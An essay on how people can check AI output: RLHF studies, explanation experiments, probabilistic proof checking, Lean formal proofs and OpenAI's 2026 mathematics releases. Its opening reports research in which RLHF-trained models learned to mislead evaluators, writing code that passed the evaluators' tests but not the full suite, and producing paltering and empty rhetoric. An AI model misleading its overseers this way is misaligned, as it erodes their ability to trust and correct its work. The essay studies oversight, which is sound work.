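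The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones, so they were not simply trying less hard. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

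For a while this was the standard example of training that misleads people without anyone intending it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast doubt on much of the evidence by re-examining the code and partially replicating the work. They found that training used passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the passage. About all the trained model could learn was to sound right, since it could not learn to be correct and the scoring model could not check whether it was.

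Chandna and colleagues then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general score, giving both models the full passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the original defects but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the original pattern was fragile even under poor conditions. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

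The replication also has large gaps, since it covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention this, though they accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

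Both sides may be partly right. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained with a judge who could not see the evidence. This is a realistic danger when reviewers approve work from its description alone. But the results are weak evidence that ordinary training, with a judge who has the relevant facts, would have the same effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of models' disregard for truth, also supports the weaker conclusion. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These measures of misleading language don't show how many people believed it.

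### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An obvious remedy is to have the system explain its answers. Fok and Weld reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the advice easier to verify. Their standard was complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding for a good reason: if the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation can improve the person's results simply by persuading them to defer to the AI without checking its advice.

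They illustrate the idea with a maze. An AI states that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding the path may take a long search, but following it with a finger takes seconds. The path works as a certificate that the maze has a solution, but a faulty path doesn't show that there is none. A path also wouldn't help much if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because a path to one exit doesn't show the distance to the others.

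The same kind of explanation can help readers check an AI's answer on one task and mislead them on another. If an AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer. If it highlights the enthusiastic phrases in a film review and calls the review positive, the reader may agree without noticing that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

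Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. By their classification, the explanation did not enable people to verify the answer in 24 of them. In 21 of those, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did beat it, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanation did enable verification, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone every time. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and four of the five successes, including the chat-assistant experiment by Bowman and colleagues, involved answering factual or reading questions.

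*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations as conflicting and suggests that explaining the AI's uncertainty may help people notice inconsistencies. In earlier work cited by *AI Knows Best?* (2025), causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. But when the AI's decision was correct and its explanation flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong.

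Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who knew enough to follow an explanation but generally could not solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from an AI. Everyone judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different material alongside the answer. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the published accuracy figures, since half the answers were wrong:

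| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong. But the second half of the table shows that people were more accurate with every kind of material than with the answer alone, and that the full reasoning text improved accuracy as much as the two-sided arguments did. The reasoning text mainly helped people accept right answers, though, and only the two-sided arguments noticeably reduced how often they accepted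 wrong ones. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence against general pessimism about explanations comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who made the explanation itself easier to check. They trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify, and as training went on, people under a time limit judged those solutions more accurately. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since people read the solution itself and could inspect each step.

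People can also do worse with an AI's suggestion than without one. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a wrong suggestion on a tedious question seems to lead people to skip careful work they could have done correctly by themselves. On questions about long texts, a correct suggestion often helped people find information they had missed. When the task was to spot deceptive behaviour, people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had overlooked.

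Some errors in an AI's reasoning are much easier to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene, with reasoning that sometimes contained a planted error. Each person saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained a mistake. They flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped an important premise or step. They also reported mistakes in sound reasoning 16% of the time, so some of the correct detections were probably luck. Confident wording cut the odds of flagging an error by roughly two-fifths compared with neutral wording, but didn't make people trust the system or agree with it more.

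This is a hard test because moral judgements have no answer key, and people might do better on arithmetic or code. But Park and colleagues also examined the unaltered reasoning of six AI models and found that omissions were the most common kind of error. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission.

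## Whether a large output can be shortened and still be checked

A reviewer with an hour to check 10,000 lines of code needs something shorter than the code, such as a summary or a certificate. A summary states what the work does and concludes, but the reader has to trust it. A certificate lets the reader test the conclusion. For example, the factors 17 and 23 show that 391 is not prime, and the reader can check this by multiplying them. If 391 were prime, no system, however clever, could find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 391.

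Most reports contain some of each. Certificates can be enormous. A certificate is useful within the hour only if it is short enough for the reviewer to test or if a computer the reviewer trusts can test it.

### The case for optimism

A yes-or-no verdict on a large piece of work can depend on a great deal of evidence, so the verdict's shortness is only a weak reason to hope for a short certificate.

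Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with the path through a maze. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that finding the certificate can be far harder than checking it, though nobody has proved this. "No" answers need not have such certificates. A finished grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a faulty sudoku has none.

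A short exchange between an AI system and a reader might settle a question that the reader could never work through alone, provided the verdict is short and checking takes little effort. Mathematicians have proved that this is possible for some exact claims.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two square matrices A and B by the schoolbook method, you compute each entry of the product from one row of A and one column of B. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, each entry takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so it takes n³ multiplications in total, or a billion for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices.

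Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product AB. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test such a claim without redoing the multiplication:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two answers differ, reject C. If they agree, start again with a new r.

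Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications, or a million here. Each trial does this three times, so 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because 20 trials take 60n² multiplications and the schoolbook method takes n³.

A correct product always passes. To see why a wrong one usually fails, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. Suppose every coin has landed except the one that d will be multiplied by. The rest of the total for d's row is then fixed. The last coin either adds d to it or adds nothing, so at most one of the two possible totals is zero. A single trial therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and 20 trials all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one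 in a million.

For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses the error. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C.

Spot checks are much less likely to catch an error than Freivalds' test. With the computation needed for one trial of the test, a checker could recalculate 3,000 randomly chosen entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix product, and would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong entry. One trial of Freivalds' test has at least a 50% chance, because it combines entries from the whole matrix.

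The guarantee holds for every wrong C, including one designed to deceive, as long as nobody can predict the coin tosses. A system that knew r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column and still pass the test. The test also doesn't reduce the amount of reading, since each trial goes through all three matrices, which is easy for a computer but impractical for a person.

### Interactive proofs and the PCP theorem

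A verifier can check much harder claims by asking the prover questions. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which studies such exchanges between neural networks, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced these exchanges, called interactive proofs, in 1985, and Shamir worked out in 1992 which claims they can establish. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can make random choices but must finish in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length.

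Shamir's result, known as IP = PSPACE, is that such a verifier can check exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is the claim that the first player can force a win in certain board games. A written certificate might have to list a reply to every possible move by the opponent, but a fairly short conversation can convince the verifier.

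The method is easiest to see with a large sum. Suppose a formula has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of its values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. No computer could add them up one by one. Assume that no input appears in the formula with a power above three, and that both sides do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number near one billion. The exchange then goes as follows:

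1. The verifier asks for the total with the first input left as an unknown, x. The answer is a short formula p(x) with four coefficients.
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, and the prover now has to defend the value of p at that number in the same way, using the second input.
4. After 100 rounds every input has a number, and the verifier calculates the original formula once.

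If the claimed total is false, the true p(x) would fail the addition in step 2, so the prover has to send a false formula. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than three values of x. At a random value out of a billion, the false formula will almost certainly give a false answer, which the prover then has to defend in the next round. Over 100 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 300 in a billion. Otherwise, the prover has to keep making false claims until the last one contradicts a calculation the verifier can do alone.

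The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which dates from the early 1990s, shows that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, whether the original proof is one page or a million pages long. A correct proof always passes, while any text offered as proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so repeating the check 20 times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in a million. This works because the rewriting spreads the effect of any error over a large part of the text.

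### What a reader of prose lacks

Both results require an exact claim, an encoding that spreads errors and a verifier that computes reliably. A person reading a report in English has none of these. If a writer drops the word "not" from one sentence, all the other sentences stay the same, so a reader who samples the report will probably miss the error. People also make arithmetic mistakes long before finishing 100 rounds.

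A computer can make up for two of these deficiencies by encoding a formal proof and carrying out the verifier's calculations. The exact claim is harder to supply. A program can't test "The change leaves everything else working as before" as written, and if somebody turns it into a statement that a program can test, a person still has to judge whether the new statement means what the firm wanted. For a forecast or strategic advice, there may be no exact statement to write. Debate between AI systems is one attempt to adapt the idea for human judges, who can't do the mathematics but can follow an argument.

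### Output that has no shorter form

One argument against compressing AI output comes from simple counting. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions at least ten bits shorter. Any method can therefore shorten fewer than one in 500 of these files by even ten bits.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to explanations of AI models. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. Rao defines an explanation as a program that imitates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret. A perfect explanation would match the model on every input, so by this definition it would have the same complexity as the model. Any much simpler explanation must differ from the model on at least one input.

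Approximate explanations can be very large too. Rao describes one made by dividing the range of each input into intervals and recording a typical output for every combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, this takes 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten, though many models will have a smaller explanation.

This argument rules out a short, complete account, but not a short check. Suppose two people each hold what should be the same terabyte of random bits. Nobody can compress the file, but they can check whether their copies match by exchanging a random number and a fingerprint calculated from that number and the file, fewer than 100 digits in all. Each needs a computer that can process the whole file, but neither has to send it.

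Rao's result is also less restrictive than it appears, because the one input on which an explanation fails may be one that nobody ever uses. Rao finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for the relevant inputs, and a reviewer usually has only one output to judge.

A short description also doesn't guarantee an easy check. For every theorem with a formal proof, we can describe one proof in a single line as the first valid proof of that statement in alphabetical order. A computer could find the proof from that description, but the search might take billions of years. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor measure of how hard something is for a person to understand, although Rao interprets it that way.

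### Theorems with only long proofs

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point to results in logic showing that some proofs can't be made much shorter within a given formal system. They think it plausible that AI systems are already producing proofs that nobody can shorten much. They illustrate the scale of formal proofs with the one Thomas Hales led for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. An argument of a few hundred pages became half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A mathematician reading 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to finish.

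How short a proof can be depends heavily on the proof system. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes an inference, given by the philosopher George Boolos, that has a proof only a few pages long. That proof uses lemmas, which are intermediate results that can be reused once proved. In a system without lemmas, any proof of the same inference would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

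Reviewers also can't receive proofs of that length, because no AI system could write them out. Any proof they do receive is small enough to store, and a computer can check it. Yu and Jia are right that reading random pieces of a raw machine proof gives little assurance, but the PCP encoding removes this weakness.

Yu and Jia propose giving each verifier a reduced version of a proof that fits the verifier's available time and effort and keeps the loss of meaning within a stated limit. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the text behind them changes, would stand in for the omitted parts. A hash can show that nobody has altered an omitted part, but not that the part was correct to begin with. Unless a trusted program has checked those parts, the reader still has only a summary. Yu and Jia also concede that no standard measure of lost meaning exists, and that some proofs may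 have no version that is both short enough and close enough to the original.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Mathematicians had long wondered whether you could colour every whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that you can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but no further than that, because every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 fails.

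They turned the question into a long logical formula requiring each triple to have at least one red member and at least one blue member. Their programs split the problem into a million cases and ruled out every one. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The three mathematicians say that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

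The two halves of the result need different certificates. For the numbers up to 7,824, the certificate is a list of colours, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, it is the proof, which took up 14 terabytes even after compression. Heule and colleagues therefore published 68 gigabytes of data from which anyone can rebuild the proof. Rebuilding it takes about 13,000 hours of processor time, and checking it takes another 16,000.

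There is also a short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825. The colour of one number is fixed, so that swapping red and blue throughout doesn't count as a new colouring. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 then have one colour, say red, and 625 and 7,800 are both blue. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. A reader with a calculator can confirm both sums in a minute. The explanation is still only a summary, because the reader has to trust a long computation for the colours of the four numbers.

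A later check gave people more reason to trust the result but did not make it more readable. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checking program that had been formally proved correct. The proof grew to 389 terabytes in that program's format, and checking it took 2,608 days of processor time, though never more than 67 megabytes of memory. People still have to confirm that the logical formula expresses the original question. The program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula has 19 lines, so a person can read it.

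This proof is therefore too large for people to read, but they can still check the result. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that a person could read.

### Capability, faithfulness and readability

A different objection is that an AI system can't outperform people while giving an account of its reasoning that is both faithful and readable. If the system does better because it uses distinctions for which people have no concepts, its account will be hard to follow unless it leaves those distinctions out, which would make it unfaithful.

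Chess endgame tables, which are databases of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, illustrate the problem. A table records only that a move wins, and the full reason it wins is a vast number of possible continuations. Someone might explain the move by saying that it brings the rook into play, but the table contains no such reason.

Rao offers a formal version, in which no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Rao also defines an explanation as a simple program that imitates the model, so this result too concerns complete accounts.

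A program can check a table that nobody can explain by comparing each entry with the entries for positions one move away. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The stated distance to checkmate must also shrink along the way. If every entry passes, the table is correct.

The objection is stronger when only the reasoning can be tested. An official who has to act on a forecast can't wait to see whether it comes true, so the reasons given for it are much of the evidence. If those reasons are readable but had little to do with how the system reached its forecast, the official may feel more confident without knowing whether that confidence is justified.

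### How much of the length is avoidable

Some machine-written proofs are long because nobody has tidied them. Aryal measured this by comparing formal proofs published by OpenAI with mathlib, a library of mathematics that hundreds of people wrote for the proof checker Lean. The comparison covered nearly 26,000 proofs from a random sample of 96 of OpenAI's 524 projects, and about 143,000 proofs from mathlib.

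A proof that needs the same intermediate result five times can establish it once and refer back to it, or write it out five times. Aryal's method begins by replacing every such reference with a full copy, which gives a size S. A is the size once the author's own worthwhile references are back in place. G is the size when a program gives a name to every repeated piece that is long enough to justify one. The share of the available compression that the authors achieved is:

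realised share = total of log₂(S/A) / total of log₂(S/G)

If S is 400 steps, A is 200 and G is 100, the author halved the proof once when it could have been halved twice, so the realised share is 50%.

| Source of the proofs | Realised share | Realised share, no automation | Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
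| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The column without automation is the fairer comparison because it leaves out proofs in which the author had Lean generate some of the steps. Those steps are very repetitive, and no author can name a piece inside them. The last column reflects a different kind of waste, since naming an intermediate claim makes a proof longer if the proof uses that claim only once.

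Mathlib is a demanding standard because its reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them. The human research projects are closer to the work OpenAI's system was doing, but they come from only two efforts.

These percentages make the waste look larger than it is, because most proofs contain little repetition to remove. Aryal's averages imply that dropping the useless claims and naming the worthwhile repetitions would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 10% and mathlib's by about 2%. Even a 10% cut would leave about 900,000 lines of a million-line proof, which would hardly help a person trying to read it.

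The method also detects only exact repetition. A mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that covers many different cases, and Aryal's figures don't include how much such lemmas could shorten proofs. Choosing a better argument may shorten them even more. Aryal cites ProofOptimizer, a model that Gu and colleagues trained to simplify formal proofs, which more than halves their length on competition problems. This is evidence against Yu and Jia's suggestion that AI systems' proofs are nearly incompressible, at least for problems of that kind.

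But a shorter proof isn't always easier to read. In mathlib, 74% of the intermediate claims are used only once, so they don't shorten the proofs that contain them, but they do organise the argument into steps.

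## Formal proofs and the part a person must still read

A program can check every step of a formal proof, but a person still has to read the proven statement and decide whether it is what they wanted to know.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a precise computer language. The number theorist Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, explains that Leonardo de Moura first developed it to certify that software has no bugs. It involves three things:

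- The formal statement is the claim, written in Lean's language.
- The proof is a series of steps leading to that claim from axioms, definitions and earlier results.
- The kernel is a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic.

Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof works like checking that a program has put a number where it needs one.

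The author enters the proof line by line. After each line, Lean accepts the step or reports an error, and it displays "No goals" when nothing is left to prove. Authors can also use tactics, automated procedures that search for the steps. Lean's kernel rejects any finished proof that contains an invalid step, so it doesn't matter if a tactic is unreliable or if the author is an AI system that often makes mistakes.

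An author can get around Lean's check in two ways, by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by adding an axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to show. Lean can list both, so a reader can rule them out in seconds.

The kernel could also be faulty. Yu and Jia mention a bug in the early 2010s that briefly allowed Coq, another proof assistant, to certify false theorems. Running a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because both would have to accept the same false proof.

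### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Kontorovich quotes an imaginary conversation that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote around 2000. In it, a mathematician asks a computer about sets that contain at least some fixed share, say 1%, of the whole numbers from 1 to N. If N is large enough, must every such set contain three evenly spaced numbers a, a + d and a + 2d? The computer says yes, because you can choose any a in the set and let d = 0.

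In Lean, the last part of that question would look like this:

`∃ a d, a ∈ A ∧ a + d ∈ A ∧ a + 2 * d ∈ A`

It reads "there are numbers a and d such that a, a + d and a + 2d all belong to A". The kernel would correctly accept a proof with d = 0. Adding `0 < d ∧` after the first comma turns this trivial claim into a difficult theorem that Klaus Roth proved in 1953.

Careful experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. The proof shows that inside a ball of radius r, the density of any packing is at most π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim was that one c works for all packings, but the formal statement allows a different c for each.

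### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. According to Quartz (2026), the manuscript was 249 pages long and the Lean proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

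Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files. The proofs take up about 21.6 megabytes, and the statements, which a person has to read, take up about 57 kilobytes. That is about 379 bytes of proof for each byte of statement.

We can convert this to reading time by counting six bytes as a word and assuming the pace of ordinary prose, 238 words a minute. But formal text is slower to read, since a single symbol can change the meaning of everything after it, so a second estimate treats the files as computer code read at 500 lines an hour, the maximum SmartBear advised for reviewers. It assumes 34 bytes to a line, the average in one of the statement files.

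| | Proofs | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 21.6 MB | 57 KB |
| Time at the pace of prose | 252 hours | 40 minutes |
| Time at the pace of code review | 1,270 hours | 3.3 hours |

Reading the proofs as code would take one person about 32 working weeks, while reading the statements would take an afternoon.

Even the slower estimate is too low for the statements, because they contain 218 definitions written for this release. A reader can rely on a definition in mathlib, Lean's main library, because many mathematicians have examined and used it, but a new definition could differ slightly from the usual one. If an expert needed half an hour to compare each new definition with its standard meaning, all 218 would take 109 hours. The statement on the closest vector problem, which concerns the difficulty of a computation used in cryptography, even has its own definitions of a computer and of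 the class NP.

Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. They don't say how many of the 218 were avoidable, and some probably weren't. Kontorovich wrote in 2025 that he could not yet even state most theorems that interested him in Lean, because the libraries lacked the necessary groundwork.

### Three layers of checking

Kallel and El Louadi divide the checking of a formal result into three layers:

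1. Does the proof establish the formal statement? The kernel answers this.
2. Does the formal statement, with all its definitions, mean the same as the original question? An expert has to judge this.
3. Is the result new and important? The field decides this over time.

They argue that no program can ever take over the second layer, checking that the formal statement matches the original question. To compare the two, a program would need the question in formal language too, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful to the original. Using another program for that judgment would raise the same problem, so a person must eventually judge whether some formal text means what the mathematicians meant.

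This argument shows that nobody can formally prove such a match, but a language model can also judge it by reading the question in English and comparing it with the formal statement. OpenAI's files described the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI systems did this, though Kallel and El Louadi caution that the label doesn't prove that no person read the statements. Whether people should rely on such a review depends on how often the reviewing model misses a mismatch, and it may miss many if it shares the translating model's misunderstandings.

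### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results concerns groups, the algebraic structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, a larger object built from it. Alain Connes conjectured that for groups that meet two technical conditions, the algebra determines the group. Two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra would refute this. OpenAI claimed to have found infinitely many such pairs.

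Within a day, a critic claimed to have traced the whole Lean proof and found that the groups failed one of the conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. The critique seemed to be machine-written, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly said what it meant.

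Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics, but their description counts against the critic. They report that the statement explicitly includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the kernel is sound, any groups that satisfy the statement meet the condition. A refutation needs only that such groups exist, even if, as they suggest, the construction might still be in doubt. An error in the English manuscript would not undermine the Lean proof either. The remaining doubt is about the other definitions. For instance, the second condition involves all the ways a group can act on certain spaces, but the Lean version considers only spaces up to a certain level of Lean's hierarchy of types. They list this as something for an expert to check and don't claim that it is a fault.

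### What the human audit found

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) brings together 18 assessments of the ten results. No confirmed error in a main result remains. But the assessments vary in depth, and three of the results, including the one on Connes's conjecture, received only one each. The 18 assessments don't come from 18 independent reviewers, and few reviewers claim to have reconstructed a whole proof. Sienicki and Sienicki also helped write some of the reviews they summarise, and used AI in preparing their article.

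They consider the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture the least settled. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another found several steps too compressed to check and asked for major ones. Neither found an error. This result also has a Lean proof, so the compressed steps make the manuscript harder to learn from more than they cast doubt on the theorem. That holds only if the Lean statement matches the published theorem, and the audit does not establish this for all ten results.

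In another case, the reviewer's early assessment wrongly reported an error in the proof about quantum games. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol. The bar meant "not", so dropping it turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The reviewer's objection was correct for the altered formula but not for the one OpenAI wrote.

Later mathematics adds some support. The researcher Zhou, with help from an OpenAI model, found a separate pair of groups that contradicts Connes's conjecture. If that construction is correct, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's argument fails, but a single pair does not confirm the claim about infinitely many groups. Another preprint strengthens the result on the closest vector problem, and the stronger result implies the original if both use the same definitions.

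Neither a Lean check nor an audit of correctness shows where an idea came from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing those papers.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. A panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

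Unlike the August results, most of these have no Lean proof. In late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

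The first errors emerged within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

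Someone must still read the statements of the results that do have Lean proofs. If 42% of the 372 groups have a Lean proof, there are about 156 statements to read. The August files had about 18 new definitions each. At that rate, and at half an hour per definition, comparing them all would take about 1,400 hours of expert time, or 35 working weeks, and would require more than one expert because nobody knows all the fields involved.

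*A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) mentions that some of the October formalisations appear to prove less than the manuscripts claim, which is some sign that this reading matters. The source for this is a Wikipedia article, so it needs confirmation.

The share without formal proofs may shrink quickly. Cosme Llópez notes that AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days of largely autonomous work, and OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs to the October collection. More Lean proofs will leave fewer undetected errors in the arguments, but people will have more formal statements to read.

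Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American, according to Infobae, that some of the texts were AI slop. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible, and that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

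### Whether mathematics needs a zero error rate

Kontorovich argues that AI-written mathematics without formal verification is unusable if it has any errors. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician who wanted to build on these papers would have to check all 100 and might still miss the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. Small error rates also compound in a long argument. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

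Mathematicians use human papers even though these contain errors too. Kontorovich argues that they can judge how reliable a human paper is from features such as the quality of its exposition, how it handles special cases and whether its claims are plausible. He thinks these features would not help readers distinguish between 100 papers produced each day by a single AI system, so they would have to be equally suspicious of every one. The October release gives his view some support, since three papers failed because of one sign error. So does an earlier test, in which OpenAI's model attempted ten research problems. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI at first thought one of these attempts was probably correct and changed its mind after experts criticised it.

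But "unusable" is too strong. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Kallel and El Louadi recount that, on the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument that they had checked themselves. The unverified argument was useful to them because they had the expertise to check it and only one argument to check. The 1,000-step calculation also assumes that nobody, including the AI system, goes back to correct mistakes.

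Formal proof doesn't bring the error rate to zero either. If one formal statement in 100 doesn't match what its author meant, the reader of 100 verified papers is in much the same position as before. Kontorovich avoids this problem by assuming that he can read formal statements well enough to catch every mistranslation. That assumption is much more plausible for a page of definitions than for a whole paper, so formal proof still helps a great deal. The assumption is less plausible for a specialist in von Neumann algebras who has never used Lean.

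### Proofs that nobody has digested

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes what mathematicians want from a solved problem as a series of stages. Somebody generates a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, meaning they understand it well enough to use its ideas in their own work, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory. AI has sped up generation and verification far more than digestion, so he expects verified proofs to pile up unread. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete even if a program has verified it.

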